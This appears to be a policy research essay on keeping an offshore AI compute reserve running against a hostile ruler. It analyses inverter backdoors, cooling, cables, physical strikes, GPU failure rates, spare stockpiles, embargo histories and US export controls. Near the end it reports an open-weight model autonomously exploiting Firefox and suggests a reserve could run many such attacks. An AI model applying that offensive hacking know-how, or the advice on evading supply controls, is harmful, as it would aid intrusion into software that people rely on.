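On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart some Chinese solar inverters and found communication devices not listed in the product documents. One of its two unnamed sources said that experts had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. According to TechCentral's copy of the story, the sources said a hidden radio could let someone bypass the firewall and switch off the equipment or change its settings.

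The Reuters story offered little evidence. Its sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had examined. The story gave no example of anyone using the devices to disable equipment, and no proof that the manufacturers had installed them for that purpose. The US Department of Energy said the extra functions "may not have malicious intent," but that buyers needed to know about them. The security expert Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" and wanted credible named sources.

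Later official warnings add a little support. The US Federal Highway Administration advised scanning solar-powered roadside equipment for hidden radios, citing federal and state-level reports, according to TimesLIVE's *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The Office of Railroad Safety's *Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) cites the Reuters story, so it is weak independent confirmation.

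A manufacturer may not need a hidden radio to disable equipment abroad, because ordinary software restrictions or update channels can be enough. In November 2024, some inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States amid a dispute over who could sell them there.

A reserve's operator can deal with the risk on its own site fairly cheaply by buying inverters from another country, taking a few apart, and checking the rest for radio signals. The inverters on the host's grid are a harder problem. Huawei alone supplied 29 percent of the inverters shipped worldwide in 2022. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, which represents competitors of the Chinese companies, estimates that Chinese inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts of Europe's solar capacity. Experts told Reuters that someone who controlled just 3 or 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption.

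Even so, a blackout would be a poor way to attack a reserve. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restored nearly all supply within a day, and a data center with a large stock of diesel can run for longer than that. The entrencher would also be attacking an entire country to reach one building. Repeated blackouts, or a sudden change in settings that damaged equipment on the grid, would be more serious.

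The European Commission is trying to reduce the risk by restricting EU funding for solar projects that use Chinese inverters (*Impacts of the EU inverter ban*, 2026). In September 2026 it refused to delay the phase-out beyond November 1, according to Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026). *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026) described a draft that month that might narrow the rules to particular companies. Funding rules affect new projects, so they do little about the inverters already installed in Europe.

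### Cooling equipment

A dense AI cluster that loses its cooling can overheat within minutes, and the chips normally slow down and then shut themselves off to avoid damage. The IEA expects that by 2027 one advanced server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Air can't remove that much heat efficiently, so newer racks increasingly use liquid cooling.

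A foreign supplier could withhold pumps, seals or electronic controllers for the cooling system. It might also interfere through the remote maintenance connections on many large chillers, but the operator can unplug those connections. Most of this equipment resembles what hospitals and factories use, so local mechanics can repair it and several countries make substitutes. The plates that carry liquid across a particular model of chip are harder to replace and belong with the other server spare parts.

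A cold climate also helps, because outside air can provide some of the cooling that chillers otherwise would for much of the year. But owners have to plan for this before they build, since the location and the design of the cooling system are difficult or expensive to change afterwards, according to the IEA.

### Submarine cables and outside links

If a reserve loses its outside network links, its distant users lose access, but the chips keep working unless they need a live location check, in which case they could stop. The chips in a cluster exchange data over cables inside the building, so a training run can continue. People on site can still use the finished models, and so can others in the host country if its domestic network works. A loss of power stops both training and use once the backup batteries and generator fuel run out.

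Seventeen submarine cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). In March 2026, the Houthis renewed their threats there while Iran closed Hormuz, so both of the region's main data routes were in conflict zones. A repair ship can usually fix a broken cable in days or weeks, but crews may not be able to enter a war zone. An entrencher could also order cable companies under its jurisdiction to stop carrying the reserve's traffic. A host with several cables, owned by companies from different countries, would be much harder to isolate.

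Some uses need only a small connection. An answer of 1,000 words takes up about 6 kilobytes, so a satellite link of 100 megabits per second could carry around 2,000 answers a second. Sending a one-terabyte model over the same link would take about 22 hours, or a courier could carry it on a disk. But satellite companies are also subject to governments. Starlink, the largest satellite internet service, belongs to the American company SpaceX, so a reserve designed to withstand an entrencher in Washington should also have a link through another operator.

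The most important users of AI compute held abroad may live under the ruler. Their connections pass through networks the ruler controls, so the ruler can block them at home without touching the undersea cables.

### Physical attack compared with supply denial

In March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates and landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. An availability zone is a group of data centers that should keep running when another group fails. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

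The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and firefighting caused water damage. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. The damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what the company's backup arrangements could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no date for restoring service, and that the UAE was considering underground data centers.

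*AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most of Amazon's customers had already resumed work in other regions. They had backups or could still copy their data, and Amazon had computers for them elsewhere. A reserve could keep copies of its models and data in several countries at little cost, but it would also need spare accelerators to run the models.

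An attacker can shut down a data center without hitting the servers. Kahn points out that chillers, diesel generators and gas turbines often stand in the open, and that losing some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. Long delivery times for replacement equipment would prolong the outage. If a strike destroyed the site's transformers and the entrencher also delayed their replacement, thousands of undamaged chips could sit idle for years. Building a new site elsewhere would also be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data center takes from 22 months in the UAE to 42 months in Germany to go from project approval to running chips, not counting any delays caused by the war.

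Withholding supplies is cheaper than an attack and easier to deny and reverse, but it is much less likely to work quickly. A site with a few days of diesel, a spare transformer and a cooperative host could keep running for a long time after losing any one foreign equipment supplier. A ruler who needed the compute shut down within a month would have to use force or persuade the host to close the site.

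Using force risks war with the host and its allies, but an entrencher might find a pretext. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, and a ruler could make the same accusation against a reserve that helped an armed opposition. Threats can also achieve part of what an attack would. Iran's military publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data center in the UAE, and by one estimate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. The war also disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, making it harder to bring in building materials. A reserve may therefore benefit more from a host with good air defenses and strong allies than from one with cheap electricity.

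## Spare parts and how fast a cluster wears out

Chips wear out even when their electricity supply is secure. If an entrencher bans the sale of spare parts to an offshore compute reserve, the ban has no immediate effect, but the reserve then shrinks at a rate that depends on how often its parts fail permanently. Published figures for accelerators imply losses of anywhere from less than half a percent to about 30 percent a year.

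### What breaks

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists what interrupted a recurring Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78 percent of the 678 interruptions. GPU memory was the most common cause, at 23 percent, followed by devices on the PCIe connections that link GPUs, drives and network cards to a server's processor, at 18 percent. Faulty GPU computation caused 7 percent, network switches and cables 5 percent, and solid-state drives 4 percent. Cooling caused only two interruptions.

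Other clusters have different weak points. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training project in which power faults caused most server failures. Faulty switch chips caused most of the problems with NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs.

The optical transceivers that send data between racks as light drop out briefly more often than they fail permanently. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) reproduces an industry slide that assumes one permanent failure per 10 million hours of use, or about 0.09 percent a year, and one short dropout per 300,000 hours. Alibaba's links between servers and their first switch failed at a rate of 0.057 percent a month, or about 0.7 percent a year. That rate includes failures anywhere in the link, and some of them were probably repairable.

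How much a failure matters under an embargo depends on who else can supply the part:

| Part | Common problem | Where a replacement could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and its memory | Bad memory cells, faulty computation | Only the same or a compatible model, new or used |
| NVLink switches and rack backplanes | Failed links | Nvidia's supply chain or another owner's cluster |
| Optical transceivers | Dropouts, dead lasers | Several makers, many of them Chinese |
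| Network cards and switches | Cards that vanish or hang | Other brands, with some redesign |
| Solid-state drives | Wear, firmware bugs | Makers in several countries |
| Power supplies | Worn capacitors and fans | Often repairable in a local electronics shop |
| Pumps, seals and cold plates | Leaks, blockages | Generic pumps; a machine shop could make many of the plates |

Memory and accelerator share a row because manufacturers seal them into one package. A technician can't swap a bad memory chip, so the reserve can lose the whole accelerator to a permanent memory failure.

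A spare drive doesn't fix a firmware bug if it runs the same firmware. Salpekar and colleagues attribute a growing number of drive failures to such a bug, which left the drives unable to write data. Only the manufacturer could supply the corrected firmware.

### Errors, repairs and permanent losses

An error is an event that the hardware or its driver logs, such as a corrupted value in memory. A repairable fault takes a machine out of service until someone resets or fixes it. A permanent loss is a part that never works again. Only permanent losses shrink a reserve, but most published statistics count errors or interrupted jobs.

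*Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, shows how much the share of failures that a restart can fix can vary. In 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 percent.

The clearest public record of GPU errors, replacements and recovery times comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 448 of its Nvidia A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 newer H100s over 146 days. The A100s logged 14,821 critical errors, but the operators replaced only four GPUs, each because it would no longer boot. The H100s logged 1,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced two. Returning a failed server to service took an average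 of 0.88 hours for A100s and 2.2 hours for H100s.

The most fragile component of the A100s was a small helper processor that takes over some of the driver's work. Nearly all of its 3,857 errors left the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The H100s had almost no trouble with that processor, but each had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as an A100. An H100 has 2.4 times as much memory but the same number of spare memory rows, which the chip substitutes for bad ones. The operators replaced two H100s, and both had uncorrectable memory errors and failed attempts to substitute spare rows.

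An early version of the study estimated that a large job would need 5 to 20 percent more GPUs than it uses, to cover for those that are down. The revised version lowers this to 5 percent, or 31 extra GPUs for a month-long job on 608, and to 2 percent if recovery takes only five minutes. These extra GPUs cover for machines that will soon return to service, so a reserve under embargo would also need a stock of parts to replace permanent losses.

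### How many chips a cluster loses in a year

In the Delta data, operators replaced six GPUs over about 1,340 GPU-years of operation. Avellar and Grunewald take from this a replacement rate of about 0.45 percent a year, or nine chips in every 2,000.

With only six replacements, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 percent. The chips were also used fairly lightly. The early version of the study reported average utilization of about 51 percent for the A100s and 20 percent for the H100s, which were still new. A reserve that trained models around the clock would use its chips much more heavily.

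Meta's 2024 account of training its Llama 3 model seems to imply a rate 20 times as high. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's total of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and GPU memory another 72. At that pace, the cluster would have almost 1,500 GPU and memory failures a year, equal to about 9 percent of its GPU count.

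The Delta figure counts GPUs that were physically replaced, while the Meta figure counts the times a GPU stopped a job, including when a reset fixed the problem or the same GPU failed again the next week. The Meta figure would be the right rate for permanent losses only if every interruption destroyed a different GPU. In Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers.

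Even so, a reserve of 0.45 percent is probably too small under an embargo, because some repairs depend on the supplier. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If the vendor refuses, those machines are lost unless local staff can fix them. At the 2 percent rate, if a quarter of the failures became permanent, the cluster would shrink by about 6 percent a year.

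The 30 percent figure comes from Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran from 2012 to 2019. According to *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Engineers traced many of the failures to a resistor that corroded in the machine-room air, and the replacement GPUs installed in 2017 lasted longer. Titan shows how much damage one bad component can do across a whole fleet, but its failure rate is a poor guide to how fast a typical cluster wears out.

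#### Evidence from Blackwell systems

Nobody seems to have published a long-run replacement rate for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The best field data come from Lablup, a South Korean company that makes cluster management software. It recorded 17 failures in 55 days in late 2025 on a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, or about 22 a year per 100 GPUs. NVLink errors were the most common type, with five cases. The Llama 3 run had about 17 interruptions of all kinds a year per 100 GPUs.

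The operators replaced at least one B200 during that time. The GPU had swapped 254 memory rows for spares, at an increasing rate, before the server stopped recognizing it. One replacement in 55 days is equivalent to 1.3 percent a year, but one event is too few for a reliable estimate.

The GB200 NVL72, one of Blackwell's largest systems, joins 72 GPUs in one rack through a copper backplane. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported in August 2025 that the backplane was still unreliable after long testing and that nobody had completed a very large training run on the system. OpenAI has since trained GPT-5.2 partly and GPT-5.3-Codex fully on these racks, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (2026).

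New hardware often becomes more reliable over its first months. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, the share available for work rose from 86.3 percent in the first month to 98.3 percent in the last. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that Meta cut the training-failure rate of its AMD MI350X chips to less than half its peak. The operator of a reserve therefore has good reason to run its machines hard for several months, while the supplier will still replace defective ones. A cutoff in the first few weeks would stop those replacements while failures were likely still common.

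### A simple model of wear-out

If a reserve starts with *N*<sub>0</sub> accelerators and loses a fraction *f* of those remaining each year, the number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *f*)<sup>*t*</sup>

The following table applies this to 10,000 accelerators with no replacements. The middle column treats every GPU fault in the Llama 3 run as a permanent loss, which is deliberately pessimistic.

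| Years | 0.45% a year (Delta replacements) | 9% a year (Llama 3 GPU faults) | 30% a year (Titan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 9,955 | 9,100 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 9,910 | 8,281 | 4,900 |
| 3 | 9,866 | 7,536 | 3,430 |
| 4 | 9,821 | 6,857 | 2,401 |
| 5 | 9,777 | 6,240 | 1,681 |

If 0.45 percent of chips fail each year, the embargo has little effect within five years. If 9 percent fail each year, the reserve loses more than a third of its chips in that time, but the rest could still do a great deal of work. At either rate, the embargo would be too slow for an entrencher who needs results within a year or two.

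The model uses the same failure rate for old and new chips. That can't be right forever, since at 0.45 percent a year half the accelerators would still be working after 150 years. Solder joints crack as they heat and cool, fans wear out and capacitors dry up. If the rate instead started at 0.45 percent and doubled every year, the reserve would still have about 8,670 accelerators after five years, but only 5,280 after seven and 2,240 after eight. The doubling is invented, but it illustrates how a cluster can lose few accelerators for years and then lose many quickly.

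*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence that older chips can keep working. The team built a cluster of 128 Nvidia V100s, a model launched in 2018, entirely from second-hand parts and used it for a year to run language models for real users. They kept 10 percent more GPUs than they needed, to cover for failures. However, they had first stress-tested the GPUs and thrown out the weak ones, and one year is too short to show when the rest will wear out.

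Operators can also slow the wear. Running accelerators below their maximum power keeps them cooler, though each chip then does less computing. Steady work puts less strain on the joints than repeated heating and cooling.

### Stored spares

A reserve with *S* spare accelerators can stay at full size for roughly *S* / (*N*<sub>0</sub>*f*) years, where *N*<sub>0</sub> is the number of accelerators in use and *f* is the fraction lost each year. With 1,000 spares for 10,000 accelerators, that is 22 years at a loss rate of 0.45 percent a year, but 13 months at 9 percent.

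At the lower rate, the reserve would probably use about 225 spares over five years, and 250 would give it roughly a 95 percent chance of having enough. At the higher rate, it would need about 4,500. An owner who doesn't know the rate could buy a few hundred spares, record every permanent loss, and order more while the supplier is still willing to sell. The supplier's government might notice the later orders, so buying the spares with the original machines would be wiser.

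Spares of older models get very cheap. Cao and colleagues found that a V100 that cost $10,000 at launch sold for about $60 by March 2026, and a 40-gigabyte A100 fell from $12,000 to $1,900. Thousands of small sellers in many countries trade these chips, and an entrencher would struggle to police all the sellers. But a model reaches the market in large numbers only after big data centers retire it, often three or four years after launch, so a reserve with the newest chips would have to rely mostly on its own spares for its first few years.

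A spare part is useful only if it works when it is needed, which can depend on software licenses as well as hardware. Lablup describes servers that stayed out of a cluster for hours after a hardware replacement because nobody had renewed their GPU licenses. The operators then switched to licenses that can move between machines. During an embargo, the supplier might refuse to issue a new license. The safest approach is to install each spare in a working server, test it under load, and store it with the firmware and licenses it needs.

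### Cannibalization and the scarcest part

When the spares run out, technicians can take working parts from broken machines, which helps most when different parts have failed in different machines.

Suppose the 10,000 accelerators sit in 1,250 servers, each with eight accelerators on a baseboard that also holds their NVLink switches. Accelerators fail at 0.45 percent a year, and baseboards at an assumed 3 percent. After five years, about 896 servers would still have all their original parts working. By moving working parts between servers, technicians could raise that number to 1,073, with 8,584 accelerators.

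The model predicted 9,777 working accelerators, and the reserve would have that many, but almost 1,200 would sit unused because no baseboards were left to hold them. With cannibalization, the size of the usable reserve depends on whichever essential part is scarcest relative to need. A few hundred spare baseboards would therefore help more than the same number of spare accelerators.

Rack-scale designs make this problem worse. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* explains that faults in systems like the GB200 NVL72 can affect several connected trays, so operators have to manage larger groups of machines together. If one backplane fails and nobody can replace it, all 72 GPUs in the rack may lose their fast connection. By comparison, if GPUs fail individually at 0.45 percent a year, a reserve of 10,000 would take about 19 months to lose 72.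 The GPUs in a rack with a failed backplane would still work, and operators might be able to use them for smaller jobs over slower links, but they would be much less useful for training a large model. Older eight-GPU servers are less efficient but easier to keep going without the manufacturer.

Identical parts of the same age also tend to fail together, which average failure rates hide. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) covers 13,224 failures of hard drives at the storage company Backblaze over three years, an average of about 1.5 percent a year. Failures came in clusters within each storage group, which typically had 1,200 drives, nearly all of one model and age. A reserve that bought its power supplies in a single batch could use up five years of spares in a few months. Buying from several batches or makers would reduce that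 risk, but the reserve would have to stock more kinds of parts.

### Two long parts embargoes

No AI cluster has gone through a long parts embargo, but Iran's F-14 fighters and Russia's Western-built airliners have. Both fleets depended on manufacturers whose governments had turned hostile.

#### Iran's F-14s

The United States delivered 79 F-14s to Iran before the 1979 revolution. It stopped supplying parts that November, after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and Iraq invaded Iran less than a year later. Western analysts estimated in the mid-1980s that 20 or fewer of the planes could fly at any one time. Those estimates may have been too low, since Iran reportedly flew 25 over Tehran in a single parade in February 1985.

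Iranian technicians stripped some F-14s to repair others and learned to make simpler parts themselves. Agents bought or stole the rest abroad. In 1985, American investigators broke up a ring that had taken F-14 parts from US Navy supplies, including some aboard the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. After the Navy retired its F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts and had many of the jets shredded to keep their parts from reaching Iran. Estimates of Iran's usable fleet in the 2010s still ranged from about 20 to more than 40.

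If 20 of Iran's 79 jets could fly after five years, the number able to fly fell by about 24 percent a year. If 40 survived after four decades, the fleet shrank by less than 2 percent a year, even including losses in combat and accidents. Availability fell fast and then leveled off as Iran found ways to get parts and used the jets less. A reserve might follow the same pattern, with availability falling fast for the first year or two while its staff learned which repairs they could do alone.

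Iran lost capability in the process. It often kept the F-14s out of combat and used their powerful radars to watch the sky for other aircraft. Their main weapon, the Phoenix missile, became scarce partly because Iran ran short of its special batteries, and engineers tried to fit a ground-launched missile instead. Many experienced Iranians had fled or gone to prison, and the American contractors who had maintained the jets had left.

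#### Russia's airliners

Russian airlines had about 980 passenger jets when the United States and the European Union banned sales of aircraft and parts to them in early 2022. Foreign companies owned 515 of those jets. Russia lost 78 planes that were abroad but kept most of the others by moving them to its own register, against the owners' wishes.

The ban did not ground Russia's airlines. They carried about 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and nearly 112 million in 2024. In June 2022 the government advised them to take some planes apart for parts to keep the rest of the foreign fleet flying through 2025, and by August Aeroflot was stripping nearly new jets. Airlines also bought parts through middlemen in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. At least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, according to customs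 records that Reuters examined. Aeroflot sent at least one Airbus to Iran for maintenance.

Engines became the scarce part. By October 2024, according to Russian press reports, 34 of the country's 66 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, mainly because of trouble with their American-made Pratt & Whitney engines. These engines needed early inspections and repairs worldwide, but Russian airlines couldn't use the official workshops. Older Airbus models with more familiar engines were easier to keep flying. An owner faces a similar choice between the newest accelerators and a well-understood older model.

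#### Where the comparison fails

Accelerators differ from aircraft in some ways that favor the reserve. An airline has to replace many parts before they fail, because a failure in flight can kill everyone on board. A failed accelerator usually just stops a job, so operators can run each one until it breaks. Software can also work around losses. Salpekar and colleagues split a training job across groups of GPUs so that the other groups can continue when one fails.

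Other differences favor the entrencher. Mechanics can overhaul an aircraft engine many times, but almost nobody outside the chip industry can repair the inside of an advanced chip. Iran and Russia were also large states with intelligence services and decades of experience in aviation. A small host country might find it harder to run a smuggling network, although it might face an embargo from only one government.

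Age also matters more for chips than for aircraft. A 20-year-old airliner carries as many passengers as it did when new, and an old accelerator does the same calculations, but newer accelerators do them with far less energy. Cao and colleagues estimate that on an average electricity grid, their second-hand cluster running a 70-billion-parameter model would cause over 40 times the carbon emissions of current hardware per token (a word or piece of a word). A reserve with cheap power could still run old chips, but it would fall further behind an entrencher who kept buying new ones, even if none of its own ever broke.

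## Refusing to sell new chips

If a government refuses to sell new accelerators to a reserve, the ones already there keep working, but the reserve stops growing while other owners keep buying. At recent growth rates, the reserve's share of the world's compute would fall by more than half each year. Only the United States could stop nearly all the supply on its own, and smugglers have evaded even its controls.

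### Who makes the chips

Making an AI accelerator takes four difficult steps. A designer draws up the circuits, and a factory prints them on silicon. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and its memory on a single base. Only a few companies can do any of these at the highest level:

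| Step | Main companies | Governments that could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, over 60 percent; Google and Amazon, much of the rest (all US) | US |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90 percent; Samsung (South Korea) and Intel (US), most of the rest | Taiwan, US |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea), a little over half; Samsung and Micron (US), about a fifth each | South Korea, US |
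| Advanced packaging | TSMC, most of it; ASE (Taiwan), Amkor and Intel (both US), smaller amounts | Taiwan, US |

The design figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry. They measure computing capacity rather than numbers of chips. The other figures are rough industry estimates from late 2025.

Nvidia's lead is less secure than it was, but that helps a reserve very little. Broadcom, which produces Google's accelerators, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million Nvidia H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. But Google and Broadcom are American too. The South Korean companies Rebellions and FuriosaAI design accelerators, but Samsung and TSMC make them in factories that depend on American technology.

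Taiwan and South Korea could also refuse to sell to a buyer. In September 2025 Taiwan announced restrictions on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, but it suspended the restrictions within days. A ruler in Seoul could withhold most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron could replace only part of it. A ruler in Beijing couldn't stop the sale of Nvidia's chips without first blockading or conquering Taiwan.

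### How US law follows a chip made in Taiwan

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. Suppose a Japanese university orders accelerators that a South Korean company designed and TSMC manufactured. The chips never enter the United States. Whether the seller needs an American license depends on three questions:

1. Is the chip powerful enough? The 2023 version of the rule multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800.
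2. Does the chip come directly from listed American software or technology, or from a factory whose essential equipment does? Every leading-edge factory uses such equipment, so the answer is practically always yes.
3. Is the chip going to a country or a company that the rule covers?

If all three answers are yes, the seller needs a license from the Commerce Department. An entrencher would only have to change the third answer to yes, by having the department add Japan or the university to the list. The department can do that without a vote in Congress.

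The US government can't easily arrest TSMC's managers in Taiwan, but it can deny their factories American machines, parts and software. That threat was enough to make TSMC drop Huawei in 2020, although Huawei had provided about 14 percent of its revenue the year before. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May, when the Commerce Department extended its export rule to cover Huawei's chips, and stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

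The rule worked less well against deception. Sophgo, a Chinese company, later ordered processor dies (bare pieces of silicon) from TSMC, and many of them ended up in Huawei's accelerators. Outside estimates of the total run to more than two million. The operators of a reserve could also try to buy chips through a front company, though TSMC has since had strong reasons to check its customers more carefully.

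A license gives the buyer little security. Under the export regulations, the department can revise, suspend or revoke any license without notice, and can order a shipment already on its way to turn back. In May 2024 it revoked licenses that had allowed Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei. It can also start requiring a license for sales that needed none before. In April 2025 it suddenly did this for further sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, which had by then imported almost $18 billion worth of the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The law exempts most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, so a buyer would have little hope of a quick injunction.

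Revoking an export license stops only the chips that have not arrived. Owners can keep using installed chips without renewing the license, unless the seller or the government made renewal a condition of use.

### The rules for likely hosts

American policy toward the countries that might host a reserve has changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited chip imports for every country outside a small group of close allies. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) calculates that each capped country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could have imported chips equal to roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027. The Trump administration dropped the framework in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

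The United States has required a license to export advanced accelerators to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since October 2023. In late 2026 it introduced a general license requirement for several more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The 2023 rules did not cover close allies such as Japan, Britain and France. A reserve in one of those allied countries could buy chips most easily today, but a hostile administration could extend the requirement to that country as quickly as it was extended to Malaysia.

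America's best-known promise to supply chips is to the UAE. The two governments announced an AI partnership in May 2025, and the press reported that it could let the UAE receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there. That November, the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

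These assurances rest on agreements between the two administrations, not on a Senate-approved treaty or an act of Congress. The chips still need export licenses, which the department can revoke, and the UAE has no court in which it could force a delivery. Its protection is political, because it has promised large investments in the United States and hosts American companies that want the chips. An entrencher might not care about the investments or the companies. Even if delivered, chips that belong to American operators would be a poor basis for a reserve, because the entrencher could give those operators orders.

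### How fast a frozen reserve shrinks

If a reserve starts with a share *s* of the world's compute and adds no chips while the world total grows by a factor *g* each year, its share after *t* years is *s* / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total capacity tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and its annual growth would then approach 2.5-fold.

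The following table starts with a reserve that has 1 percent of the world's compute:

| Years after the refusal | World compute doubles yearly | Grows 2.5-fold | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.40% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.16% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.064% | 0.037% |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.010% | 0.004% |

Even if growth slows to a doubling every year, the reserve loses 97 percent of its share in five years. At the 2.5-fold rate, an owner who stockpiles twice as many chips before the refusal delays the decline in their share by only nine months.

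These figures may understate the loss for a reserve that mainly runs finished models, because newer accelerators have improved in memory and communication as well as raw speed. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If that growth continued, a reserve that started with 1 percent of the world's agent capacity and added no chips would have 0.05 percent after two years.

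A reserve's size relative to the ruler's compute matters more than its share of the world's compute. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. A ruler who took over all the American machines would start with 72 times as much compute as a reserve with a 1 percent share. If the ruler's compute then grew 2.5-fold a year while the reserve got no new chips, the ruler would have about 7,000 times as much after five years.

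That assumes everyone keeps supplying the entrencher. If Taiwan and South Korea stopped selling to an entrencher in Washington, growth in American compute would slow sharply too. TSMC has begun making Nvidia's chips in Arizona, but the first wafers, in October 2025, still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

### What old chips can still do

Better algorithms would let the frozen chips do more. If the compute needed to train a given model keeps halving every eight months, the rate Egan cites, it will fall about 180-fold in five years. A reserve with 1 percent of today's compute could then train a model that, with today's algorithms, would take nearly twice the world's current compute to train in the same time.

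This figure is optimistic because the trend may not last five years, some new methods bring their largest gains only on very large clusters, and others rely on number formats that older chips don't support. The reserve's operators would also need to obtain the methods. The leading American companies keep much of their research secret, and an entrencher could force them to keep all of it secret. The operators would then depend on published research, defecting engineers, work by their own AI systems, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

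Open-weight models are already useful for serious work. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which Epoch's researchers had the Chinese model GLM 5.3 attack the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to exploit the flaws they corrected. It broke into six recent versions without human help, for about $1,000 each, but didn't manage the same with Chrome. The owner of a few thousand old accelerators held in reserve could run a great many such attempts, and could also use the model to find flaws in their own software.

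Besides translation, tasks that need only enough compute include analyzing leaked documents, summarizing news for people under censorship, writing software, and advising an opposition movement on law or logistics. A reserve could support most of this work with a cluster far too small to train a leading model.

In other work, what a reserve can achieve depends on how much compute the ruler has. A reserve could not keep up in training the most capable model or in automating AI research, where the side with more machines can run more experiments and use the results to speed up its research further. Hacking falls somewhere in between. Attacking a fixed piece of software takes less compute as models improve, but a ruler with thousands of times as much compute can find and patch the same flaws first. The ruler's propaganda may likewise evade detection if the ruler can test each message against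 the detectors before releasing it.

Refusing to sell new chips would therefore most damage a plan that requires the reserve to match the entrencher's AI. A plan to keep opponents informed, organized and able to use good models could keep working for many years without new chips, as long as the existing hardware lasted.

### Chips that get through anyway

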